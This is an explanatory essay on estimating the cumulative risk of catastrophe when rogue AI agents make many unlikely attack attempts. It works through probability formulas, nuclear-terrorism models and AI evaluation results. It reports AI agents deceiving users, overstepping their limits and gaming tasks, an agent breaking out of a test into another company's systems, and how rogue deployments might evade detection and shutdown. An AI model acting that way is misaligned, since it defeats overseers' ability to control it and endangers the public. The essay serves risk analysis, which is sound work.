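# Estimating the cumulative risk of catastrophe when persistent AI agents make many unlikely attack attempts

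## The question: small chances, many attempts, and agents that do not stop

Cumulative risk is the chance that something happens at least once over a period in which it has many opportunities to happen. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year will probably stay dry this year, but it has roughly a one-in-four chance of flooding at least once during a thirty-year mortgage. The same reasoning applies if a population of AI agents, programs that plan and act on their own for long stretches, escapes human control and tries for years to kill large numbers of people. Each attempt is very unlikely to work, and the quantity to estimate is the chance that at least one does. Whether such agents would ever pursue that goal is a separate question, and the estimate has to assume an answer to it.

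The case for worry starts from the fact that an attacker needs only one success, while the defenders have to stop every attempt. The classic statement of this asymmetry comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 an IRA bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. It killed five people and injured 31, according to The New World's *‘We only have to be lucky once’*, but Thatcher was unhurt. The Journal reports that the IRA claimed responsibility later that morning, admitted that it had been unlucky that day, and added, "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always."

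This is correct as a claim about probability, given two conditions that the IRA left out. The chance of success must not fall from one attempt to the next, and the attempts must continue. Neither is guaranteed. Police tracked down the man who planted the bomb, according to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, and he went to prison. The IRA called its last ceasefire in 1997, about thirteen years after the bombing, without having killed Thatcher, who died of a stroke in 2013.

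The asymmetry conflicts with an equally natural intuition that a hard task stays hard however often someone tries it, just as a lock stays shut when a thousand people try the wrong key.

Both intuitions can start from the same estimate, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that a first attempt succeeds. Each attempt might have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, in which case a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Or there might be a one-in-a-thousand chance that the attackers' method works at all. If it does, the first try succeeds, and if it doesn't, more tries won't help, so the chance of success after a thousand attempts is still one in a thousand. Nobody could tell these two situations apart by watching a first attempt fail. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 600, and a large part of estimating the risk is deciding where a real case falls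 between them.

Three complications account for most of the difference between the actual cumulative risk and the figure for repeated rolls of a die. Attempts may fail for a shared reason, as when someone keeps trying the wrong key, so extra attempts add less risk than they seem to. A failed attempt may also alert the authorities and set off a crackdown that prevents later ones. Both of these lower the total. Attackers may also learn from failure, which raises the total because the hundredth attempt then has a better chance than the first.

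### What the terms mean

For this estimate, a *rogue AI agent* is an AI system that acts over time with no person or organisation in control of it. Newspapers use the phrase more loosely. Veiga (2026), in the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, wrote that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it received. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), published in March, uses the term in this looser sense. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had gone far beyond their task by breaking out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive later told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model (thezvi, *AI #179 Part 2*). An agent that its developer can still switch off is not rogue in the strict sense, even if it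 has misbehaved badly.

A *sub-frontier agent* runs on a model weaker than the best current ones and has no access to a large data centre. These agents deserve separate attention because the strongest models mostly run on computers that a few companies own and monitor, whereas a weaker model may run almost anywhere. Because the label is relative, an agent that counts as sub-frontier this year may be more capable than anything that existed a year or two earlier.

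An *attempt* is one complete effort to cause a catastrophe, which ends when it succeeds, the agents abandon it or somebody disrupts it. A thousand copies working on a single plan are making one attempt, and an agent that fails at a step and repeats it is still making the same attempt. The definition matters because an estimator who counts every retry as a new attempt, but gives each one a whole plan's chance of success, can make the estimated total risk almost as high as they like.

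A *catastrophe* is a mass-casualty event with a death toll above a threshold that the estimator sets in advance, and an attempt is a *success* only if it causes one. The threshold has to be set first because whether an attack succeeded depends on how success is defined. The Brighton bombing failed if the aim was to kill the prime minister, but succeeded if the aim was to kill members of the governing party. Likewise, if the threshold is 10,000 deaths, an attack that kills 500 people counts as a failure, however terrible it is. Changing the threshold changes the chance of success, so two people who quote different risks may simply be using different thresholds.

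The *cumulative probability* is the chance that at least one attempt in the period under study causes the catastrophe. It depends mainly on two quantities. The *per-attempt success probability*, *p*, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The *number of attempts*, *n*, is how many the agents make in that period.

Attempts are *independent* if knowing the result of one doesn't change the probability that another succeeds, as with throws of a die. Attempts by many copies of one AI model probably aren't independent, because every copy has the same knowledge and blind spots. If the first ten failed at the same point, an observer would expect the eleventh to fail there too.

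### Why software might keep trying

Human groups that use violence weaken over time as members grow old, quarrel or go to prison, often taking their skills with them. Groups with political aims can also negotiate a settlement. The Brighton statement ended with an offer, as quoted by the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016): "Give Ireland peace and there will be no war."

Software lacks several of these weak points. Anyone who has a model's weights, the file of numbers that determines how it behaves, can start another copy with all the same skills. Deleting one running agent therefore achieves much less than arresting one bomb-maker. Copies also do not age, and another attempt takes mainly computer time, at least for the work done on a computer. But an attempt to kill many people has to reach the physical world at some point, and there an agent can run out of money and materials like anyone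 else.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks agents could support themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes his essay about "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a similar path in 2024. In a video on METR's work, Wiblin (2026) described a test from the spring of 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and an instruction to make as much money as it could. It made nothing across four runs. Developers have released stronger models since, so later agents may do better, but the result shows that writing excellent software and earning a living are different abilities.

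A population of rogue agents could also end in several ways. The owners of the computers it runs on can switch them off once they notice, or it can run out of money. Defenders will also have their own AI. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, arguing that the world will need powerful AI that reliably serves its developers' intentions, partly to protect against rogue agents in real time.

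The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in the summer of 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to shut off a model in a crisis. As thezvi pointed out, no such switch can exist for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A sub-frontier agent would most plausibly run on one of these models. The realistic threats to such an agent are detection, one machine at a time, and lack of money.

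### Where things stood in late 2026

The most thorough public evidence on whether rogue agents could survive comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies gave it nonpublic information about how they used these models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or made one that could withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

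METR found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived their users or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. More computing power helps with that, which Wiblin identifies as the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. None of this behaviour resembles a campaign of mass killing, so an estimate that assumes such a campaign goes well beyond this evidence.

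Wiblin also explains why gaining a small foothold is much easier than keeping it. Agents can gain one if they have generous permissions and there is a gap in the monitoring. To keep it, they have to take many steps without a serious mistake, while people could notice them through cloud logs, billing records or network monitoring. Once someone is suspicious, investigators can compare these records, and the agents need all of them to fit the same innocent explanation. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. He estimated that a model would have to take so many actions to achieve anything meaningful that the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

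Agents did well where they could make many small tries and get quick, clear feedback on each. They did much worse where trying was difficult or risky, and there they often made errors of judgement that a competent person would have avoided. An attempt at mass casualties looks like the second kind of task, because feedback would come slowly and a failure could bring the police. This is a reason to doubt that agents like those of early 2026 would improve quickly from one attempt to the next. It is weaker evidence about their successors, since AI companies are working hard to fix this deficiency.

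METR's reassuring finding applies only partly to agents outside a company. METR studied agents on a company's own systems, with the company doing the searching. If agents were scattered across rented servers in many countries, no single investigator would have access to all the logs, though the agents would also lack the computing power and inherited permissions that made it so easy to start a rogue deployment inside a company. The finding may also soon be out of date, since METR itself expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Veiga reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and warned that, if companies did not spend more time on safeguards, a swarm of agents could be capable of seizing the internet within a year, perhaps within six months.

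METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, supports the same distinction between starting a rogue deployment and keeping it running. Some cases came close in severity to what a minimal rogue deployment would require. Making such a deployment able to withstand a determined shutdown effort "appears well beyond" the abilities METR observed. Because the catalogue relies mostly on public reports, METR could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or had not disclosed.

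Estimates of how many rogue agents are already at large are only informed guesses. Joshua Achiam, who became OpenAI's chief futurist in February 2026 and left the company that summer, wrote that the number was not obvious, but that "I wouldn't be terribly surprised if the number was greater than zero already". His remarks appear in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*. He thought any that existed were probably not very good at what they did and would not survive long without substantial human support, but he expected many within a few years. He wanted people to model how many there would be and what resources they might command, and he called a strategy of pure containment or alignment wishful thinking.

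Achiam nevertheless guessed that the outcome would be nowhere near as catastrophic as people predict. He argued that loss of control comes in degrees and that it is unclear what coercive power rogue AIs would have. The blog that quotes him disagrees because modern societies run on software that such agents could seize, from the financial system to the electric grid. That dispute is mostly about *p*, the chance that an attempt does enormous harm. His forecast of a growing population bears on *n*, the number of attempts, which can change independently of *p*. Many weak agents might make a great many attempts, each with almost no chance of success. He gives no count and no method for checking his guess.

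In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had broken into other people's systems and out of the environments meant to hold them, but that full escape remained hypothetical. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a rogue population attempting mass casualties. This provides very little evidence about *p*, because a record with no known attempts is as consistent with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt as with one in a million.

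## The starting calculation for independent attempts

The easiest way to calculate the cumulative probability from *p* and the number of attempts is to work out the chance that every attempt fails, then subtract it from one.

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, two of them both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The only alternative to n failures is at least one success, so:

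cumulative probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For two thousand attempts that each have a one in a thousand chance of success, the formula gives an 86% probability of catastrophe. Adding up the chances would give 200%, because addition counts a future with two successful attempts twice, even though one success is enough to cause the catastrophe.

### The product np

When *p* is small, a simpler expression gives almost the same answer. The natural logarithm of 1 − p equals −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on, and for a small *p* every term after the first is negligible. So (1 − p)^n is very nearly e^(−np), where e is the constant 2.718, and:

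cumulative probability ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

With 100 attempts at 1% each, the exact formula gives 63.4% and the approximation gives 63.2%. With three attempts at 30% each, the figures are 65.7% and 59.3%, so the approximation is poor when each attempt has a decent chance of working. If *p* is one in a thousand or less, the difference is negligible.

In the simpler expression, *p* and *n* appear only as a product. A thousand attempts at one in a million carry the same risk as ten attempts at one in ten thousand. The product np is the average number of successes to expect if the agents carried on regardless of results. As an illustration, take a rogue population that makes 1,000 attempts a year for ten years, so that *n* is 10,000:

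| Per-attempt success probability | np | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 3,333 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Over 10,000 independent attempts, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per attempt adds up to a risk of about 1%, while a one-in-ten-thousand chance makes catastrophe more likely than not, even though both chances sound negligible.

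The cumulative probability rises from about 10% to 95% as np goes from 0.1 to 3. Below that range, it is roughly equal to np, so a tenfold error in *p* produces a tenfold error in the result. Above it, catastrophe is close to certain, and further attempts hardly change the probability. Anyone who quotes a cumulative probability of 30% is therefore implicitly claiming to know np to within a factor of a few, which is a strong claim when people disagree about *p* by factors of thousands.

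You can also use the formula in reverse to check other people's estimates. If someone quotes a cumulative probability P, then np is −ln(1 − P), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a P of 30%, np is 0.36. Someone who quotes 30% and expects 10,000 attempts must believe that each has about a one-in-28,000 chance of success, and it's fair to ask for their reasons.

The odds of at least one success are even when e^(−np) is one half, which happens when np is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. This takes about 0.69/p attempts, or roughly 6,900 if p is one in ten thousand and 690,000 if p is one in a million.

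### Attempts at a yearly rate

Nobody knows in advance exactly how many attempts there will be. It is more natural to assume an average rate of *r* attempts a year over *t* years, and to accept that the actual number will come out somewhat above or below *rt*. If attempts begin at random moments, independently of one another, and each succeeds with probability *p*, then successes arrive at an average rate of *rp* a year. Statisticians call this a Poisson process, and the chance of at least one success in *t* years is:

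cumulative probability = 1 − e^(−rpt)

This is the earlier approximation with *rt* in place of *n*, but here it is exact. Doubling the rate of attempts has the same effect as doubling the number of years or doubling *p*. If the rate changes over time in a known way, the expected total number of attempts replaces *rt*.

Some people skip *r* and *p* and start from the chance of a catastrophe in a single year. In a 2018 piece from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's press, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison attributes an argument of this kind to the investor Warren Buffett, who would not let his companies insure against nuclear terrorism. The argument is that if the chance of a successful attack is 10% each year for 50 years, an attack at some point is almost certain. The arithmetic is right, since 1 − 0.9^50 is 99.5%.

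However, a small yearly risk eventually leads to near-certainty only if it doesn't shrink too fast. If the yearly chance started at 10% and halved every decade, the cumulative probability would reach 87% after 50 years and never rise much further. A single yearly figure also doesn't show whether the danger comes from many attempts that are each very unlikely to succeed or from a few with a better chance, and the two call for different defences.

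### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

The best-known use of the formula for a mass-casualty attack is Matthew Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). Bunn was responding partly to earlier models that gave every site with bomb material a fixed chance of theft, so the risk grew in proportion to the number of sites. He thought it more realistic to assume that a few groups would make a few attempts.

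His numerical example has two groups capable of trying, each with a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in a given year. That gives 0.6 attempts a year, or about six in a decade. An attempt takes one of four routes to a weapon or its material, and each route has its own chance of working:

| Route | Chance that an attempt takes it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
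| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so an average attempt has a one-in-five chance of getting that far. The group then has a 40% chance of ending up with a working weapon and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.4 and 0.7 gives a *p* of 0.056, or 5.6%.

Bunn puts these numbers into the formula to get a yearly probability of 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%. Over ten years, that becomes 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or 29%. The fractional exponent makes little difference here, even though nobody can make 0.6 of an attempt. The version with a yearly rate gives 28.5% for the same inputs.

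Bunn offers his inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. Readers could choose quite different attempt rates, for example. He counts three to six known attempts in the previous fifteen years, or 10% to 20% per year for each of two groups. His 30% rate allows for undetected attempts. With only the known attempts and the same *p*, the ten-year risk would be between 11% and 21%. Attempts for which there is no record therefore account for nearly two thirds of his headline figure on the lower count of known attempts, and up to a third on the higher count.

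The model also allows at most one serious attempt per group per year. Bunn notes that a shorter time unit, such as a month or a week, would relax this limit. The limit hardly matters for two terrorist groups, but a population of software agents might start many attempts in a year, so an estimator should use the yearly rate from the start for such agents.

Bunn then uses the model to compare policies, and here there is a mistake. He imagines a counterterrorism effort that removes 20% of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%. The number of attempts falls from 0.6 to 0.48 a year, and *p* should fall from 0.056 to 0.056 × 0.6, which is 0.034. Bunn's printed calculation has 0.034 × 0.6, which is 0.02. He appears to have started from the yearly probability of 0.034 instead of the per-attempt 0.056. (He might also have applied the 40% cut twice. Because the original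 rate of attempts and the remaining share of *p* both happen to be 0.6, either slip gives the same number.)

The printed ten-year risk is 9.4%, and he describes the policy as cutting the risk threefold. With the correct *p*, the yearly risk is 1.6% and the ten-year risk is about 15%, so the policy roughly halves the risk. He could have caught the error quickly by checking the product *np*. The policy leaves 80% of the attempts, each with 60% of its former chance of success, so *np* falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of its original value. That reduction is too small to cut the original 29% risk by two thirds.

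The slip changes a comparison between policies. Bunn's other main example is a programme of better security at nuclear sites, which halves the chance of success for both kinds of theft, cuts the black-market chance by 40% and reduces attempts by 20%. He correctly calculates its ten-year risk as 14%. Counterterrorism looks clearly better at the printed figure of 9.4%, but the two policies are about equal once the slip is corrected.

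### Mueller's twenty barriers

John Mueller, a political scientist who has long argued that governments exaggerate the danger of nuclear terrorism, reached a very different answer in a 2008 conference paper, *The Atomic Terrorist*. He listed 20 barriers that a terrorist group would have to overcome in what he considered the most likely scenario. Failure at any one ends the attempt. In a later chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he again described the task as a series of difficult hurdles to clear in sequence.

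If the group has an even chance of clearing each barrier, which Mueller considered generous, its chance of clearing all 20 is one half to the power of 20, or one in 1,048,576. With a one-in-three chance at each barrier, it falls to about one in 3.5 billion.

Mueller also considered many attempts. If each attempt has a one in 1,048,576 chance of success, a hundred attempts give a cumulative probability of about one in 10,000. If the chance of passing each barrier is one third, a hundred attempts give about one in 35 million. In both cases *np* is so small that the cumulative probability is approximately 100*p*. Even at the higher of the two probabilities, it would take about 727,000 attempts to reach a 50% chance of at least one success.

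This is the same formula that Bunn used, with different numbers in it. Exchanging their inputs shows where the disagreement lies:

| Per-attempt success probability | 6 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bunn: 5.6% | 29% | 99.7% |
| Mueller, one half per barrier | 1 in 175,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Mueller, one third per barrier | 1 in 580 million | 1 in 35 million |

Mueller's calculation allows for a hundred attempts and Bunn's for only six, but Mueller's still gives a tiny risk because its *p* is much smaller. Changing *n* from Bunn's value to Mueller's raises *np* about seventeenfold, while changing *p* from Bunn's value to Mueller's generous one lowers it by a factor of nearly 60,000.

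The two estimates of *p* look much closer when expressed as the chance of getting past each barrier. For 20 barriers to give Bunn's 5.6%, a group would need a chance of a little under 87% at each one. Plenty of sensible people could disagree about whether a capable group has a 50% or an 87% chance of getting past a particular barrier, but over 20 barriers that disagreement changes the overall probability by a factor of about 60,000.

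In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), Allison objects to the list of 20 steps itself, arguing that Mueller's approach "misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment". A group would have to complete some of the steps before trying to acquire material, so for any group that makes such an attempt, those steps have a 100% chance of success. He argues that other steps are unnecessary, such as having a technically sophisticated team already in place in the target country. He also disputes the assumption that the owners of stolen material would notice the theft. In 18 documented cases involving bomb-usable material, nobody had reported the seized material missing.

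His objection greatly changes the result. At even odds per barrier, removing one from the list doubles *p*. If five of the 20 don't belong on the list, *p* rises to one in 32,768, and the risk over a hundred attempts is about 0.3%. If ten don't belong, that risk is about 9%.

If an attempt begins when a group sets out to acquire material, *p* excludes the earlier steps, but *n* must also exclude the groups that failed at them. If an attempt begins when a group first takes up the idea, *p* is lower and *n* is higher. Either starting point gives the same *np*, provided that the estimator uses it for both numbers. Combining a *p* that starts late with an *n* that starts early makes the risk look much larger than it is, and the opposite combination makes it look smaller. Estimates for AI agents would need the same consistency, because agents might begin a great many plans and drop nearly all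 of them at the first difficulty.

Even specialists can confuse probabilities per attempt, per year and per decade. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, reviewed estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism and found that they differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. They report expert estimates of annual probability ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. But the upper figure is Allison's forecast for a decade, and better-than-even odds over a decade can mean as little as 6.7% a year. The lower figure is Mueller's estimate for a single attempt, which is an annual probability only if there is one attempt a year.

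Correcting the units still leaves Bunn's *p* about 200 million times Mueller's lower figure. But anyone comparing two estimates should first check whether each number is per attempt, per year or per decade.

Downes and Hobbs go further. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that there is too little relevant data to give it a meaningful probability, and they regard numerical estimates of its likelihood as misleading. Bunn based his black-market figures on just two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which managed to buy nuclear material. This is a persuasive argument against quoting 29% as if it had been measured, and it applies more strongly to AI agents because there are no known attempts by them of any kind. Downes and Hobbs still think such models can help people structure their thinking and see where they disagree. Swapping Bunn's and Mueller's inputs does this,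 and it shows that further argument about the number of attempts would settle very little between them.

### What the formula assumes

There is a version of the calculation that holds for any series of attempts, whether or not they are independent. Write p1 for the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p2 for the chance that the second succeeds given that the first failed, p3 for the chance that the third succeeds given that the first two failed, and so on. The chance that all of them fail is then:

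(1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × … × (1 − pn)

The starting formula replaces every term in this product with the same 1 − *p*. This is valid only if the attempts are independent, *p* is the same for every attacker and at all times, defenders do not respond to failures, and attackers do not learn from them.

Of these four assumptions, the constant chance of success is the easiest to drop. If attempts are independent but have different chances of success, the sum of those chances replaces np and the rest of the calculation stays the same. A few attempts can account for much of that sum. A single attempt with a 1% chance adds as much to it as 10,000 attempts at one in a million, so an estimator who carefully counts many weak agents but overlooks one strong group may miss half the risk.

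The other three assumptions are harder to defend when the attackers and defenders can think. Downes and Hobbs point out that fixed probabilities come from engineering, where components have stable failure rates, whereas terrorists change their plans. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which eventually killed as many civilians. Bunn acknowledges that adversaries may respond to better security by recruiting more people and improving their tactics, but his equations don't include this response. Mueller's multiplication by a hundred also leaves out what defenders would learn from foiled attempts, as he points out himself.

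Even when these assumptions fail, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. If each of 1,000 attempts has a one-in-a-million chance of success, after allowing for anything the agents might learn along the way, the cumulative probability is at most one in a thousand. It could be far lower if the attempts would all fail for the same reason. A low *np* is therefore reassuring whether or not the attempts are independent, as long as the estimate of *p* is sound. The attempts must be roughly independent, though, for a high *np* to be alarming.

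## Estimating the chance that one attempt succeeds

AI agents have made no known attempts at a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate *p* by counting how often they succeed. The usual substitute is an event tree, a model that splits an attempt into steps, gives each step a chance of success and multiplies the chances. Engineers used event trees to assess the reliability of nuclear reactors, and analysts of terrorism later adopted them, as Downes and Hobbs recount. Bunn's calculation is a small event tree, and Mueller's 20 barriers form a long one without branches.

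An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a decision to attack, and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. The chance of following a path to its end is the product of the chances along it. If several paths end in catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe is the sum of their chances. Each chance along a path has to be conditional, meaning the chance that an attacker who has passed all the earlier steps also passes this one.

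The result is extremely sensitive to the numbers that go in:

| Chance of success at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% |

Modest disagreements about each step compound, as in the comparison of Bunn and Mueller. With 20 steps, raising the probability of success at each step from 0.7 to 0.9 raises *p* about 150-fold. The chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts would be 0.1% at 0.5 per step, 55% at 0.7, and practically 100% at 0.9.

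Errors distort the product most when they are all in the same direction. Suppose each of 20 figures is wrong by a factor of 1.2. If some are too high and others too low at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of a little over two. If all 20 are too low, the product is too low by a factor of 38. One person usually fills in the whole tree, and someone who is too pessimistic or too optimistic about one step will probably be the same about the next.

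The number of steps is also partly the estimator's choice. Splitting a step with a 50% chance of success into two should leave the overall chance unchanged, so each half needs a chance of about 71%. But someone who writes down 50% whenever they are unsure will get a lower *p* by drawing a more detailed tree. A quick check is to merge the steps into five or six stages, estimate those afresh, and see whether the two answers roughly agree.

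### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying average chances gives the wrong answer when several steps depend on the same cause. Suppose half of all rogue populations are capable and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half are less capable and pass each step 10% of the time. The average chance of passing a step is 50%, and multiplying that over 20 steps gives about one in a million. But the capable half passes all 20 steps 12% of the time, so the true average is about 6%.

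A population that has passed the first step is probably a capable one, so its chance of success rises from the 50% average to 82% at the second step and 89% at the third. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the right answer, while using 50% at every step does not. A strong underlying model, plenty of money or inattentive defenders could each link the steps in this way by making all of them easier.

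Shared causes therefore help the attacker within an attempt, where every step must succeed, by making successes come together. They have the opposite effect across a series of attempts, because the attacker needs only one success and any others that come with it are wasted.

Succeeding at one step can also make a later step less likely to succeed. An agent that hurries through its purchases saves time but may attract attention that ruins a later step, and one that spends its money early has less left for later steps. In such cases *p* is lower than the product of the steps' average chances of success.

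An estimator's own uncertainty has the same effect as a shared cause. If the chance of success per step is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, the average *p* for a 20-step attempt is 4%, about 50 times the result from using 0.7 alone. That 4% shouldn't be used in the formula for independent attempts, though, because the correct per-step value, whichever it is, would apply to every attempt.

### Retries within a step

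The tree so far includes only one try at each step. If an agent can try a step three times without anyone noticing, and each try has an independent 0.5 chance of success, the step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. The chance that twenty such steps all succeed is 0.875^20, or about 7%.

Two extra tries per step raise *p* about 70,000-fold, to 7%. The agent makes at most 60 tries in total. With only one try per step, it would need about 75,000 complete attempts to reach the same 7% chance of success. Retrying a step is far more efficient because the agent keeps the progress it has already made.

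How much retries help depends on what a failed try costs. Let *s* be the chance that one try works, and let *d* be the chance that a failed try exposes the agent and ends the attempt. After a failure that nobody notices, the agent is back where it was before the try. If it can keep going until it succeeds or someone catches it, its chance S of completing the step satisfies S = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)S, which gives:

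S = s / (s + d − sd)

An agent that can retry a step keeps going until the step works or a failure exposes the agent. If each try works one time in ten and each failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the agent, the agent completes the step 99% of the time and a chain of 20 such steps 84% of the time. If each try works half the time but each failure has an even chance of exposing the agent, the agent completes the step only 67% of the time and a chain of 20 about once in 3,300 tries at the whole chain.

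An agent can take many digital steps without anyone noticing. It can write a program, test it on its own machine and fix it as often as it likes, and it can revise a plan or redo a calculation. Each failure wastes only some computing time. But trying to enter someone else's system can leave entries in that system's logs, and a bank may notice an account opened under a false name.

Steps in the physical world usually allow fewer attempts. A failure may use up materials that the agent must buy again. A supplier who refuses a strange order may remember it, and someone the agent asks for help may go to the police. Even successful steps leave records that investigators can compare later.

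A realistic tree would have both kinds of step. Suppose that all 20 steps have a 0.5 chance per try, and that 15 of them allow three quiet tries while five allow only one. Then *p* is about 1 in 240. Unlimited quiet tries at the 15 steps would raise *p* only to 1 in 32, because the agent would still have to pass the other five on the first try. An estimator with limited time should spend most of it on the steps that allow only one try.

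### How far retries help real AI agents

The 7% figure also assumes that the three tries are independent, but tests of AI agents suggest that their retries are far from independent. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The models worked on software, mathematics, medical and general expert problems and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, they were told after each submission whether it was right.

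On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software-engineering problems, the success rate rose from about 53% after the first submission to about 68% after the last. Three independent tries, each with a 53% chance of success, would have reached 90%. The 53% is an average over problems that a model nearly always solves and problems that it almost never solves, and retries add little to the success rate on either kind. On three of the five problem sets, including this one, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model started repeating essentially the same answer.

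METR's tests of software agents show the same pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of cases in which one model attempted the same task several times. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of these cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. If retries raise each step's chance of success from 0.5 to only 0.65, instead of 0.875, a 20-step chain succeeds about once in 5,500 attempts, instead of 7% of the time. That is still about 190 times as often as with no retries.

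Repeated attempts also help more when the agent learns whether each one worked. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, scores rose by 25 percentage points if the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if they weren't. An agent can often get this kind of feedback by running its own code, but not for a plan that nobody has ever carried out.

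Agents can also continue one attempt for longer instead of starting a new one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests from early 2026, run with the security company Irregular, that gave agents far larger budgets of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have made those tasks look impossible.

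At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A rogue agent with a little money could afford many such runs without a large data centre. But the newer models gained more from the extra tokens than the older ones did, so a sub-frontier agent would probably gain less from the same spending.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, more computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the gains on cyber tasks to every step of an event tree.

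### What success on long tasks implies

Some tests measure how often an agent completes a whole attack, which avoids having to guess the chance of success at each step. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an agent has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 tries, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

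If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 60% success rate would mean passing each one 98.4% of the time, retries included. Six successes in ten tries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but the implied chance per step still stays between about 96% and 99.6%. Event trees are so unreliable because small errors in the estimate for each step compound over a long chain. Working backward from the overall success rate shrinks the error, so even a rough measurement of a long chain gives a good estimate of its average step.

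A figure of 0.5 per step is therefore much too low for digital work of this kind. But the test network was small, the agent began with access to it, and there were no defenders to notice when it failed and tried again. AISI cautions that these results do not show how agents would perform against defended systems in the real world. The tests also did not cover the steps between controlling a computer and killing people.

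A plan for mass casualties might take months of work, far longer than any of these tests, so an estimator needs to know how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, with time measured by how long a human would need. He based this on METR's software tasks. The model fits tasks made of many small subtasks that must all succeed, and it implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance at a ten-hour task would have a 25% chance at 20 hours and about 0.1% at 100 hours.

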